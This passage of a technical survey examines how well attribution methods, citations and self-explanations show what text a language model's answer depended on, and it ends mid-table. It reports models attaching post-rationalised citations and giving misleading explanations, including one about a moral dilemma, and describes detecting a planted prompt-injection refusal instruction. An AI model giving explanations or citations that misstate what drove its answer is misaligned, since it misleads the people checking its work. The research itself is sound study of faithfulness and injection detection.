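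The human markings were no more reliable. The team judged 45.3% of 108 crowdworkers' annotations correct. This isn't directly comparable with the models' figure, because the human sample covered only the generated reports, while the models' sample also included propaganda. But it shows that a crowdworker's markings are a poor standard of truth for this task. The models also made clear mistakes of their own. One model claimed that wind speed data didn't exist when it did, and sometimes a model marked a passage as an error while explaining that it was correct.

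Annotators who mark evidence can record how necessary each sentence is. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course of Hospitalization* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) pairs 134 patients' questions with hospital notes. Annotators labelled each sentence as essential to the answer, supplementary, or not relevant. Clinicians who reviewed these labels changed 23% of them, most often from essential to supplementary. A second review changed another 15%, more than half of them also from essential to supplementary. The experts often agreed that a sentence was relevant but disagreed about whether the answer needed it.

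Language models differ in similar ways. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which uses several models to find evidence for claims in scientific papers, reports that the models usually selected the same core evidence but different amounts of surrounding text. When several passages were valid evidence, some models found only part of it.

When human labels separate essential sentences from supplementary ones, a score can penalise a model for missing an essential sentence without penalising it for citing a supplementary one. Suppose a note has six essential and five supplementary sentences, and a model cites four essential sentences, one supplementary and one irrelevant. If only essential sentences count as correct, precision and recall are both 4/6, so F1 is 0.67. If both kinds count as correct and the model is expected to cite them all, precision rises to 5/6 but recall falls to 5/11, and F1 is 0.59. A fairer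 score would accept both kinds when calculating precision but require only the essential ones for recall. F1 would then be 0.74, lowered only by the two missing essential sentences and the one irrelevant citation.

Soni and Demner-Fushman calculated the first two of these scores. The best model, Llama 4, reached an F1 of 51.8% on essential sentences. Scores fell when supplementary sentences also counted, because recall dropped more than precision rose. Precision rose because some citations that had looked wrong were to supplementary sentences, but the low F1 on essential sentences means the models were clearly making real errors too. The models' citations matched the clinicians' markings best when the models wrote the answer first and added citations afterwards.

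## Measuring which passages an answer depended on by removing them

A model can cite exactly the passage an expert marked, even if that passage played no part in its answer. Context attribution estimates how much each part of the supplied text, called the context, contributed to what the model wrote. It extends ERASER's deletion test from classifiers to generated answers. A generated answer isn't chosen from a fixed list of labels, so researchers track the probability that the model would write the same answer again, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

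In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call attribution "corroborative" if it finds text that supports a statement and "contributive" if it finds text that caused the model to write it. Suppose an article says that a company's profit fell to £3 million, and the model writes that it fell by £3 million. Nothing in the article supports this, so a corroborative method should return nothing. A contributive method should return the sentence that the model misread, which is what someone correcting the mistake needs to see. Conversely, an article may state a fact that the model would have written anyway from memory, so the article supports the statement but didn't cause it.

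### How ContextCite works

ContextCite is a contributive method that works on any language model whose token probabilities are available:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep or delete it.
3. Give the model the shortened context and the question, and record the probability of the original answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 times in all.
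5. Fit a formula that predicts these results from which sentences were kept. It has one weight per sentence, and the weights are the attribution scores.

Write *v*ⱼ = 1 if sentence *j* stays in the context and 0 if it doesn't, and *p*(*v*) for the resulting probability of the original answer. The method converts each probability to log odds, *g*(*v*) = log[*p*(*v*) / (1 − *p*(*v*))], because a sum of weights can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. It then chooses a constant *b* and weights *w*ⱼ to minimize

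average of [*g*(*v*) − *b* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ]² + *λ* Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

The squared part measures how badly the formula predicts the results. The penalty on the size of the weights, known as LASSO, sets a sentence's weight to exactly zero unless the sentence improves the predictions enough.

Suppose the question is when a library closes on Fridays, the model answers "At six", and the context has three sentences:

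1. The library has a new café.
2. The library closes at six on Fridays.
3. Parking behind the building is free.

Four rounds of coin tosses might give these results:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "At six" | Log odds |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

The log odds are 5.14 higher whenever sentence 2 is present, and the other sentences make no difference. With a small *λ*, the fitted weights are 0, about 5.1 and 0.

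ContextCite is similar to LIME, but it weights all the shortened texts equally, while LIME gives more weight to those that resemble the original. Each shortened text is missing half the sentences on average, so a sentence's score reflects its effect across many shortened contexts, not only the effect of removing it alone from the full context.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example where 32 deletions were enough to estimate weights for 98 sentences, though ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If *k* of *d* sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as *k* log *d*, so a much longer context needs only slightly more runs as long as *k* stays small.

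The formula assumes that the effects of sentences add up. This assumption fails when several sentences contain the same fact, which is also a problem for other deletion tests. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. To check the fit, a user can hold back a few of the random deletions and see whether the scores predict their results.

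When the method scores one sentence of a longer answer, it leaves the earlier sentences of that answer in place, which can hide an indirect dependence on the context. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the sentence before it, so removing the birth date from the context may hardly affect the age, even though the model originally got it from that date.

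### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution scores in two ways. The top-*k* log-probability drop measures what happens when the *k* highest-scoring sentences are removed:

log *p*(answer | full context) − log *p*(answer | context without the top *k*)

In the library example, removing sentence 2 gives log 0.90 − log 0.05 = 2.89. A method that wrongly ranked the café sentence first would score 0.

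The linear datamodeling score measures how well the sentences' scores predict the effects of new random deletions. For each deletion, the researcher adds up the scores of the remaining sentences. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. Scores of 0, 5.1 and 0 would get a perfect 1, since the probability is high exactly when sentence 2 remains.

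Both tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about whole Wikipedia articles, news articles to summarize, and HotpotQA. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention-based scores did nearly as well on Llama 3 8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so they aren't a dependable substitute.

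### Using the scores to check answers

If the sentences that caused a statement don't support it, the statement is more likely to be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They had Llama 3 8B answer each question, used ContextCite to find the sentences that had most affected the answer, and asked the same model whether the answer followed from those sentences. The model's probability of "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better when it saw only these sentences than when it saw the whole context. Answering again from only the top-scoring sentences also improved accuracy. This can help when the model used the right sentences but irrelevant text interfered, though not when it used the wrong sentences.

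The scores can also reveal prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the model in a document. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one of the exceptions, text planted in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted text, so that sentence was apparently the cause, even though no one would cite it as support for a refusal.

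### Reducing the number of runs

ContextCite's 32 runs take about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although they can happen in parallel and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer. Leave-one-out, which deletes one sentence at a time, needs a run for each sentence. The Wikipedia articles in the tests average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872.

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation. It reuses calculations between runs, tests large sections before the sentences inside them, and can use a smaller model in place of the original. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half, scores the pieces, and continues with only the highest-scoring ones. The scores account for both the effect of removing a piece and how much the piece alone raises the answer's probability. TokenShapley avoids deletion runs by comparing the model's internal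 representations of the answer with those of the context.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared these methods in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. The table gives their results on HotpotQA. Higher values are better throughout.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: top-1 drop | Llama 3 8B: correlation | Qwen3 8B: top-1 drop | Qwen3 8B: correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ContextCite | 41.66 | 0.87 | 45.20 | 0.87 |
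| AttriBoT | 23.29 | 0.76 | 92.24 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 22.32 | 0.71 | 88.65 | 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 0.88 | 0.12 | 3.47 | 0.12 |

Across three datasets and three models, ContextCite's correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, so its scores predict the effects of deletions well. The top-1 drop is harder to interpret. An exact leave-one-out search would by definition get the highest value, so ContextCite's lead over AttriBoT on Llama must come from AttriBoT's shortcuts or some difference in the setup. Trinh and colleagues also warn that each test favours methods that resemble it. The correlation test makes random deletions, as ContextCite does, and the top-1 drop measures the effect of a single deletion, as leave-one-out does. LIME had a similar advantage on ERASER's comprehensiveness score.

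None of these methods guarantees that its estimates are accurate. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, gave such a guarantee for leave-one-out. They replace the choice between keeping and deleting a passage with a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted). Turning the dial up reduces the attention that the model can give the passage. The output then changes smoothly, and the result of deleting passage *i* can be written as a series:

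*φ*(without *i*) = *φ*(full context) + *T*₁ᵢ + *T*₂ᵢ + *T*₃ᵢ + …

Here *φ* is a measurement such as the log probability of the answer, *T*₁ᵢ is the slope as the dial starts to turn, and the later terms correct for curvature. One gradient calculation gives the slope for every passage. The method estimates the later terms by varying all the dials together in random directions. It then completely deletes the passages whose estimates seem least reliable and measures the result.

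For an allowed error of *ε*, the number of runs is at most a constant times

√log(1/*ε*) / *ε*

however long the context is. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to the same kinds of measurement can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The accuracy guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the terms of the series to shrink quickly. If ‖*T*ᵣ‖ is the combined size of all the terms of order *r*, including those for interactions between passages, then it must satisfy

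‖*T*ᵣ‖ ≤ *α* / 4ʳ

for some *α*, and the error is then at most *εα*. With *α* = 1, the limits are 1/4 for the slopes, 1/16 for the next order and 1/64 for the one after. For the guarantee to be useful on long contexts, *α* must also not grow with their length. If a model isn't stable, the method makes the same number of runs but its estimates may be wrong.

The evidence that language models are stable is still limited. Liaw and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B on a single prompt with 12 short passages, one of which gave the colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. The terms shrank over the four orders measured, but this result covers only the 11 irrelevant passages, because the team had first set aside the passage with the answer and measured its effect directly. They call the test a proof of concept and say that deleting each of the 12 passages in turn might have been faster.

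The constants are also large. For an *ε* of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the proof's settings require more than 70,000 runs, so the guarantee would save no runs on a prompt of a few thousand tokens. Each run also calculates several orders of derivatives, which requires access to the model's internals. The result is important as theory, but ContextCite is more practical for now.

### When the model already knows the answer

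Suppose the context says that Paris is the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 with that sentence and 0.98 without it. The log-probability drops by only 0.01, although the sentence fully supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores may seem unintuitive, but say they result from measuring what caused the answer instead of what supports it.

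Even as a measure of cause, a low score is ambiguous, because removal shows whether the model needed a passage, not whether it used the passage when it was there. The model may not have used the passage at all and answered from what it learned in training, or it may have taken the answer from the passage and relied on training only when the passage was gone.

Trinh and colleagues studied this in July 2026 by controlling what the models knew. They fine-tuned models on cybersecurity texts and compared attribution scores before and after. Without any context, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, which shows that the models had learned from the texts. Each of the 1,987 questions came with six relevant passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the models weren't fine-tuned on.

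Fine-tuning changed the rankings of the passages a great deal. Trinh and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56 across three models. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33, so in the worst cases the rankings agreed hardly more than chance. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell overall, as expected if the models needed the passages less. TokenShapley's scores, which don't depend on the answer's probability, shifted only slightly. Repeating the comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the reordering comes from the new knowledge and how much from fine-tuning itself.

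The team then adapted each method to label passages as already learned by the model or new to it. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct labels were based on where each passage came from, not on whether the model used its memory of it. Still, it means users can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or already familiar to the model.

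Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that helps to answer the question should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its contents. Such a score would measure something closer to support. A score meant to show what changed the output should fall when the model no longer needs the passage. This becomes a problem if a system discards low-scoring passages, because it could throw away the sentence a reader needs to verify the answer. A simple precaution is to ask the question once with no context. If the model gives the same answer, low scores are weak evidence about which passages are relevant.

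### Whether highlights find the text the model used

A chapter of Sun's thesis avoids this ambiguity by using contexts that contradict what the model learned in training. The study first appeared in October 2025 as *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. In one example, the model has to complete "Newport County A.F.C. is headquartered in". Without the context, it answers "Newport", but the context places this Welsh football club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the context, and a good highlight should include that word. In another version, a second passage places the club in Calgary, so the answer also shows which passage the model used.

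Sun tested integrated gradients and three other methods that score individual tokens, on five models with up to 7 billion parameters:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a meaningless filler and measures the effect on the answer.
- The attention method uses the weights of one attention head, a component that decides which tokens to draw information from, in the model's last layer.
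- MechLight, which is new, looks through all the layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, and highlights the tokens that this head attends to.

One test measured how well the five highest scores in the context show whether the answer came from the context or from the model's memory. When the two contradicted each other, feature ablation typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty about the source, MechLight 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention about 9%. When the context had two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, and feature ablation removed 17.9%. These are poor results for explanations meant to show users where an answer came from.

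MechLight was the best method overall, but Sun's test gave it an advantage by supplying both candidate answers and which of them the model gave. MechLight needs this information to choose a head, and someone checking an ordinary answer usually doesn't know what the model would otherwise have said.

All four methods were also biased by position when the context contained two long passages. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one, even when the model had taken its answer from the other passage. Swapping the passages didn't remove the bias.

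The methods often scored other tokens above the answer itself. Sun measured this with the answer token's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the token has the highest score, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on. With one contradicting passage, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for feature ablation, while attention averaged 0.147. So even the best method typically ranked two or more other tokens above the word the model had copied. Every method did worse on the longest contexts, where the answer often fell outside the top ten.

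Sun then read 50 failures from each of four datasets, in which the model had copied its answer from the context but none of the top five tokens matched it. In short contexts, the highlights often fell on punctuation or words such as "The", which explain nothing about the answer. In longer ones, they tended to fall on names and descriptions near the answer, which a reader might well accept as near misses. Some highlights fell on words in the question instead, such as "Who" or "In what country".

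Sun's tests did not include ContextCite, which has an easier task because it scores whole sentences rather than single words. The tests also cover only short answers that contradict the model's memory. When the context and the model's memory agree, the answer doesn't show which of them it came from, and Sun notes that there is no comparable standard for judging highlights in that case.

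## Whether a model's own quotations show what drove its answer

The text a model cites as evidence may not have influenced its answer. Asking for citations does avoid the roughly 32 extra model runs that ContextCite needs to estimate which sentences an answer depended on. Suppose a user gives a model two documents and asks for the capital of Germany. One document says it is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. That document supports the answer, but it may have had no effect, because nearly any language model could give this answer from its training alone.

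In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use this example to introduce post-rationalisation, in which a model produces an answer on other grounds and then attaches a passage that happens to support it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model documents found by a search.) They call a citation faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Most evaluations of citations check only whether the document supports the statement.

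Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Those documents can't have influenced the answer, so every such citation is a post-rationalisation. Other systems give the model the documents first and have it cite them as it writes, which means the citations can be faithful but doesn't guarantee that they are.

### Planting the answer in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the second kind, Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They used real users' questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

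1. The model answers a question and cites its sources.
2. The researchers take a cited statement, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the model makes the same statement, the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for it.

The added words have no context, so they support nothing. If the model cites them, it probably found them by matching words. The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases, and the percentages below cover only those cases.

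| Where the researchers added the statement | Model cited the altered document (%) |
|---|---:|
| A random document | 12 |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57 |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55 |

Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is too strong. The figure is the share of planted statements that received a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. The model may also have read the answer in the original document and then cited the altered one as well because it contained the same words. That would be a bad citation, but the answer would still have come from a document. The experiment does show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a document on the right topic. The much lower figure for random documents suggests that matching words are usually not enough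 by themselves.

### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal parts of Llama 3.1 8B that decide whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answers it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. After writing "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model either opens a square bracket to begin a citation or writes a full stop. The researchers measured its preference as the bracket's score minus the full stop's.

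They then used activation patching, which copies the numbers at one place inside the model from one run into the other. The effect of a patch is

(*d*ₚ − *d*ᵤ) / (*d*ᵣ − *d*ᵤ)

where *d*ᵣ is the preference with the relevant document, *d*ᵤ is the preference with the unrelated one, and *d*ₚ is the preference in the unrelated run after the patch. If these are 4, −2 and 1, the patch restores half of the difference.

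The word "Uganda" in the question strongly affected whether the model cited. The question is the same in both runs, but the model's internal representation of "Uganda" differs depending on whether the word has already appeared in the document. Patching that representation could restore or break the citation. Many other parts of the model also contributed, mostly in the middle layers. Corrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but no single head could restore much of it. The representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most influential parts. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that name matching may determine whether the model cites, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

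This fits the planting experiment, but the evidence for two separate processes is incomplete. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't tell how far the two processes overlap. Their unrelated documents were also randomly chosen facts, so the model could nearly always find the document that answered a question about Uganda by matching the name. A harder test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

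The parts they found do affect whether the model cites. Multiplying the output of the relevant parts by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations, and multiplying the output of others by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. But on HotpotQA, where the model had to cite every necessary document and no others, amplification raised the share of correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%. Making a model cite more or less in this way also doesn't make its citations more faithful, since the change may not affect where the answer comes from.

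### Deleting what the model quoted

If an answer depended on the quoted passage, deleting that passage should change the answer more than deleting other text would. Shen (2026) made this comparison in *SAE-Audit*, using 250 clinical trial plans. Two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, estimated the probability that each trial would stop early and cited up to five pieces of evidence with verbatim quotations. Shen then deleted the quoted passages and, separately, the same number of random passages of similar total length.

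| Model | Average change, quoted passages deleted | Average change, random passages deleted | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 |
| Concept probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 |

The concept probe, Shen's own predictor, detects concepts such as "specific tumor stage" from the internal activity of a smaller language model and adds up a learned weight for each. Its explanation lists the concepts with the largest weights, so it is almost certain to name concepts that affected the prediction.

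The quotations were only slightly better than random text at identifying what the language models' predictions depended on. For 37% of the trials, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability after the text it had quoted was removed. Some of this is due to rounding. The model used only 14 probabilities, all multiples of 5%, so a small effect could disappear. The averages also count the size of each change regardless of its direction, so any random variation between runs raises both averages and pulls their ratio towards 1.

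The task also matters, and model-written evidence may be more faithful when the text contains something definite to rely on. A trial plan rarely contains a sentence that settles whether the trial will stop early, and the models were only modestly better than chance at predicting this. When Shen asked for the number of participants instead, the ratio was about 1.8 for both language models and the probe.

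A program could not find 16% to 19% of the quotations in the trial plan, even when it allowed for small differences in wording, so Shen's deletion test cannot use them.

### Rankings of classroom sentences

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared the sentences that language models chose as evidence with SHAP's rankings. Like Shapley value sampling, SHAP scores each sentence by the average change in the model's output when it is added to others. The texts were transcripts of 15-minute segments of primary-school mathematics lessons, which experts had scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Nine language models scored the transcripts and, in response to a separate prompt, gave the numbers of the ten most influential sentences. Eight smaller models, including versions of BERT, learned the task from scored examples, and SHAP ranked the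 sentences by their influence on these models.

The researchers then removed each model's top ten sentences one at a time and rescored the transcript with that model. The table shows the average fall in score per sentence for the six models they also tested with random sentences of similar length.

| Model | Source of the ranking | Ranked sentences removed | Random sentences removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
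| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Qwen3 235B's own ranking produced the largest fall. They also ran SHAP only on the smaller models, so the comparison changes both the explanation method and the model. The smaller models hardly responded to the text. Their average error was about one point, the same as giving every transcript the median score.

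The measure may also have put the language models at a disadvantage. It keeps the sign of each change, so the average is the total change after ten removals, divided by ten. If a model correctly names five sentences that raised its score and five that lowered it, the effects may cancel out and make the ranking look worthless.

The sentences chosen by SHAP and by the language models overlapped by only one or two in ten. Removing just SHAP's top sentence from a transcript often shifted the language models' scores, even though SHAP had chosen that sentence for a different model. This suggests that the language models' own lists missed some of the text that affected their scores.

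### Missing the evidence or misreading it

A model can also quote the right passage and still get the answer wrong. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) examined such errors in GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using 300 examples from each of five datasets with human-marked evidence. They accept that a quotation written on request may not show how the model reached its answer, which they call internal faithfulness. They instead study external faithfulness, or whether a mistake in the quotation signals a mistake in the answer.

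GPT-4's quotations matched the human evidence better when its answer was right. On MultiRC, the F1 was 0.71 for right answers and 0.59 for wrong ones, and on trial reports it was 0.62 and 0.38. The gap was far larger on scientific claims, at 0.76 and 0.11, but part of that gap is probably automatic. When an abstract contains no evidence about a claim, annotators mark nothing, so a model that wrongly finds support has to quote text they didn't mark.

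Elbakian and Carton then gave each model the examples it had got wrong, with the human evidence alongside the document. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's errors in each category.

| Dataset | Missed evidence, right once given it | Missed evidence, still wrong | Found evidence, right once given it | Found evidence, still wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiRC | 12 | 24 | 22 | 41 |
| Scientific claims | 10 | 14 | 60 | 16 |
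| Personal attacks | 0 | 6 | 34 | 60 |
| Health claims | 73 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Trial reports | 26 | 32 | 16 | 26 |

When GPT-4 got health claims wrong, it was usually because it hadn't found the evidence, which it could interpret when someone pointed it out. On MultiRC, it more often found the evidence but misread it. The third column contains cases where the model found the marked evidence but seems to have been misled by other text. The high figures for scientific claims in that column and for personal attacks in the last column should be read with caution. If people marked nothing in a harmless comment, a model that mistakes the comment for an attack apparently counts as having found all the evidence.

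The researchers also deleted the human evidence from documents where the model had failed to quote it. On four of the five datasets, GPT-4 still gave the right label in more than half of these cases. The researchers attribute this to other valid evidence in the document, which would make many apparent misses harmless. This is plausible because documents often repeat facts, but the model could also have known the answer or guessed it, especially where there were only two labels.

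Asking a model for evidence can also change its answer. On four of the five datasets, GPT-4 was about four or five percentage points less accurate when it quoted before answering than when it answered first. A quotation can influence the answer only if it comes first, because only then is it part of the text when the model writes the answer. Even when the quotation comes afterwards, the passage it came from might have influenced the answer.

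### The dispute over testing self-explanations

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such results. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that standard faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, which are a model's explanations of its own output. It cites the random variation and sensitivity to small edits described earlier, and adds that a language model can ignore the text and answer from its own knowledge. For example, a model may still call a review negative after a researcher removes every word that expresses an opinion. It may also refuse to answer because the edited text looks strange.

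The refusals are a problem for a deletion test, but the test should partly detect reliance on what the model already knows. If a model cites a sentence as the reason for its answer but gives the same answer without it, then either the explanation is wrong or something else can replace the sentence. The paper acknowledges that this behaviour can count as evidence of unfaithfulness. It proposes also judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act on them. Better tests of faithfulness would then be more necessary because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

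Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a test that deletes nothing. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar input. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then sees the description of another patient who differs in one or two respects, and guesses what the first model will say about that patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

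(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 33%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so for the best models explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The cases came from real tables of data about patients, employees and other subjects, so the altered inputs were ordinary descriptions without gaps. Mayne and colleagues also ran two models repeatedly to measure random variation. With that variation, a perfect predictor would have scored 78% for one model and 91% for the other. The actual scores were about 35%, so randomness can't explain most of the shortfall.

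But an explanation can help with prediction without revealing anything specific to the model. To test this, the team replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family. This is evidence that they contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. The other models' explanations still scored between 28% and 33%, about nine tenths of what the model's own scored, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could also have given.

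Between 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These explanations were free text, and quoted spans would probably help a predictor less. A highlight on a patient's age suggests that age mattered, but not whether a higher age made the diagnosis more likely. It also can't express a rule such as "avoid active measures". But it does imply that changing something outside it should usually not change the answer. In the dilemma, highlighting the two groups' equal numbers would have wrongly implied that their sex was irrelevant, and swapping the groups would have revealed the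 error.

The same test could therefore work for spans, with random highlights of equal length and highlights from another model as controls. The main difficulty would be finding the altered texts, because contracts and news articles seldom come in pairs that differ in only one or two respects, whereas a table of patients contains many such pairs.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

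Teaching a model to identify what affected its answer is difficult because the correct explanations depend on the model, so no annotator can supply them. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) generated approximate explanations by experiment. They hid each word of a text in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. They used the word with the largest effect as the correct explanation in training, where the model had to list the word, rewrite the text with it blanked out, or replace it so that the prediction would change.

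The test checks whether carrying out the explanation changes the model's prediction. These are the percentages of explanations that passed before and after training for Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2:

| Task | List the word | Blank it out | Replace it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment of short posts | 14.0 → 25.5 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 59.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17.7 → 29.9 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 24.3 → 19.2 |
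| Topic of news | 18.5 → 28.1 | 14.9 → 26.5 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

The scores look low partly because removing one word often doesn't change a prediction. On a sample of the sentiment data, even the words found by experiment passed only 30.4% of the time, so 25.5% is fairly close to the most this method could achieve. Training on correct labels instead of explanations brought little improvement, which suggests that the gains didn't come from extra practice at the task. But the training and the test both involve removing words, which gives this kind of training an advantage, much as LIME has an advantage on ERASER's comprehensiveness score.

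Some of the gain transferred between formats. Models trained to list the important word for sentiment also became better at blanking it out and replacing it, without training on either. Transfer to new tasks was weaker and appeared reliably only for listing. After training on sentiment, the pass rate for listing rose by 7.2 percentage points on pairs of sentences and 4.4 on news. Listing was also the only format in which training on single words consistently improved explanations of several words. This is encouraging for rationale extraction because listing is the closest of the three formats to selecting spans.

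Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it correct ones. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the altered version would say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the model earns a reward for mentioning "secretly" in its explanation, and if the answer stays the same, it earns the reward for leaving the word out.

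The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose 50 insertions change the answer and 50 do not, and the model mentions 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The correlation is then 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores 0.

Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on tasks the models had not been trained on. It transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B became somewhat better at reporting the influence of a user's stated opinion, but Qwen3 8B did not. Training on opinions did not improve either model's reporting on random words.

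Cheah and colleagues got a different result with ordinary training on examples. They taught models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, and the correlation between these answers and the truth rose above 0.66. But the same models still failed to mention the influential words when they explained their decisions without being asked about the insertion.

Neither study trained models to quote whole sentences from long documents. Extending Doi and colleagues' method to sentences would bring back the problem of repeated evidence, so the training data would have to include the effects of hiding several sentences at once.

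## Whether highlighted evidence helps people check a decision

A highlight may help a reader notice that a model's answer is wrong even if it reveals little about how the model reached that answer. Researchers test this by having people judge a model's outputs with and without highlights. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports one such experiment with 480 online workers. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed what share of an earlier group had called each one toxic: up to a quarter, a quarter to half, half to three quarters, or more.

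The highlights came from the extractor that the same team had built in 2018 to find every personal attack in a comment. Useful highlights should let people overrule a model when it is wrong, so the team deliberately included many comments that the model had misjudged, and the model was right about only 37.5% of the comments in the study.

| Help given | Right (%) | Toxicity underestimated (%) | Toxicity overestimated (%) | Seconds per comment |
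|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
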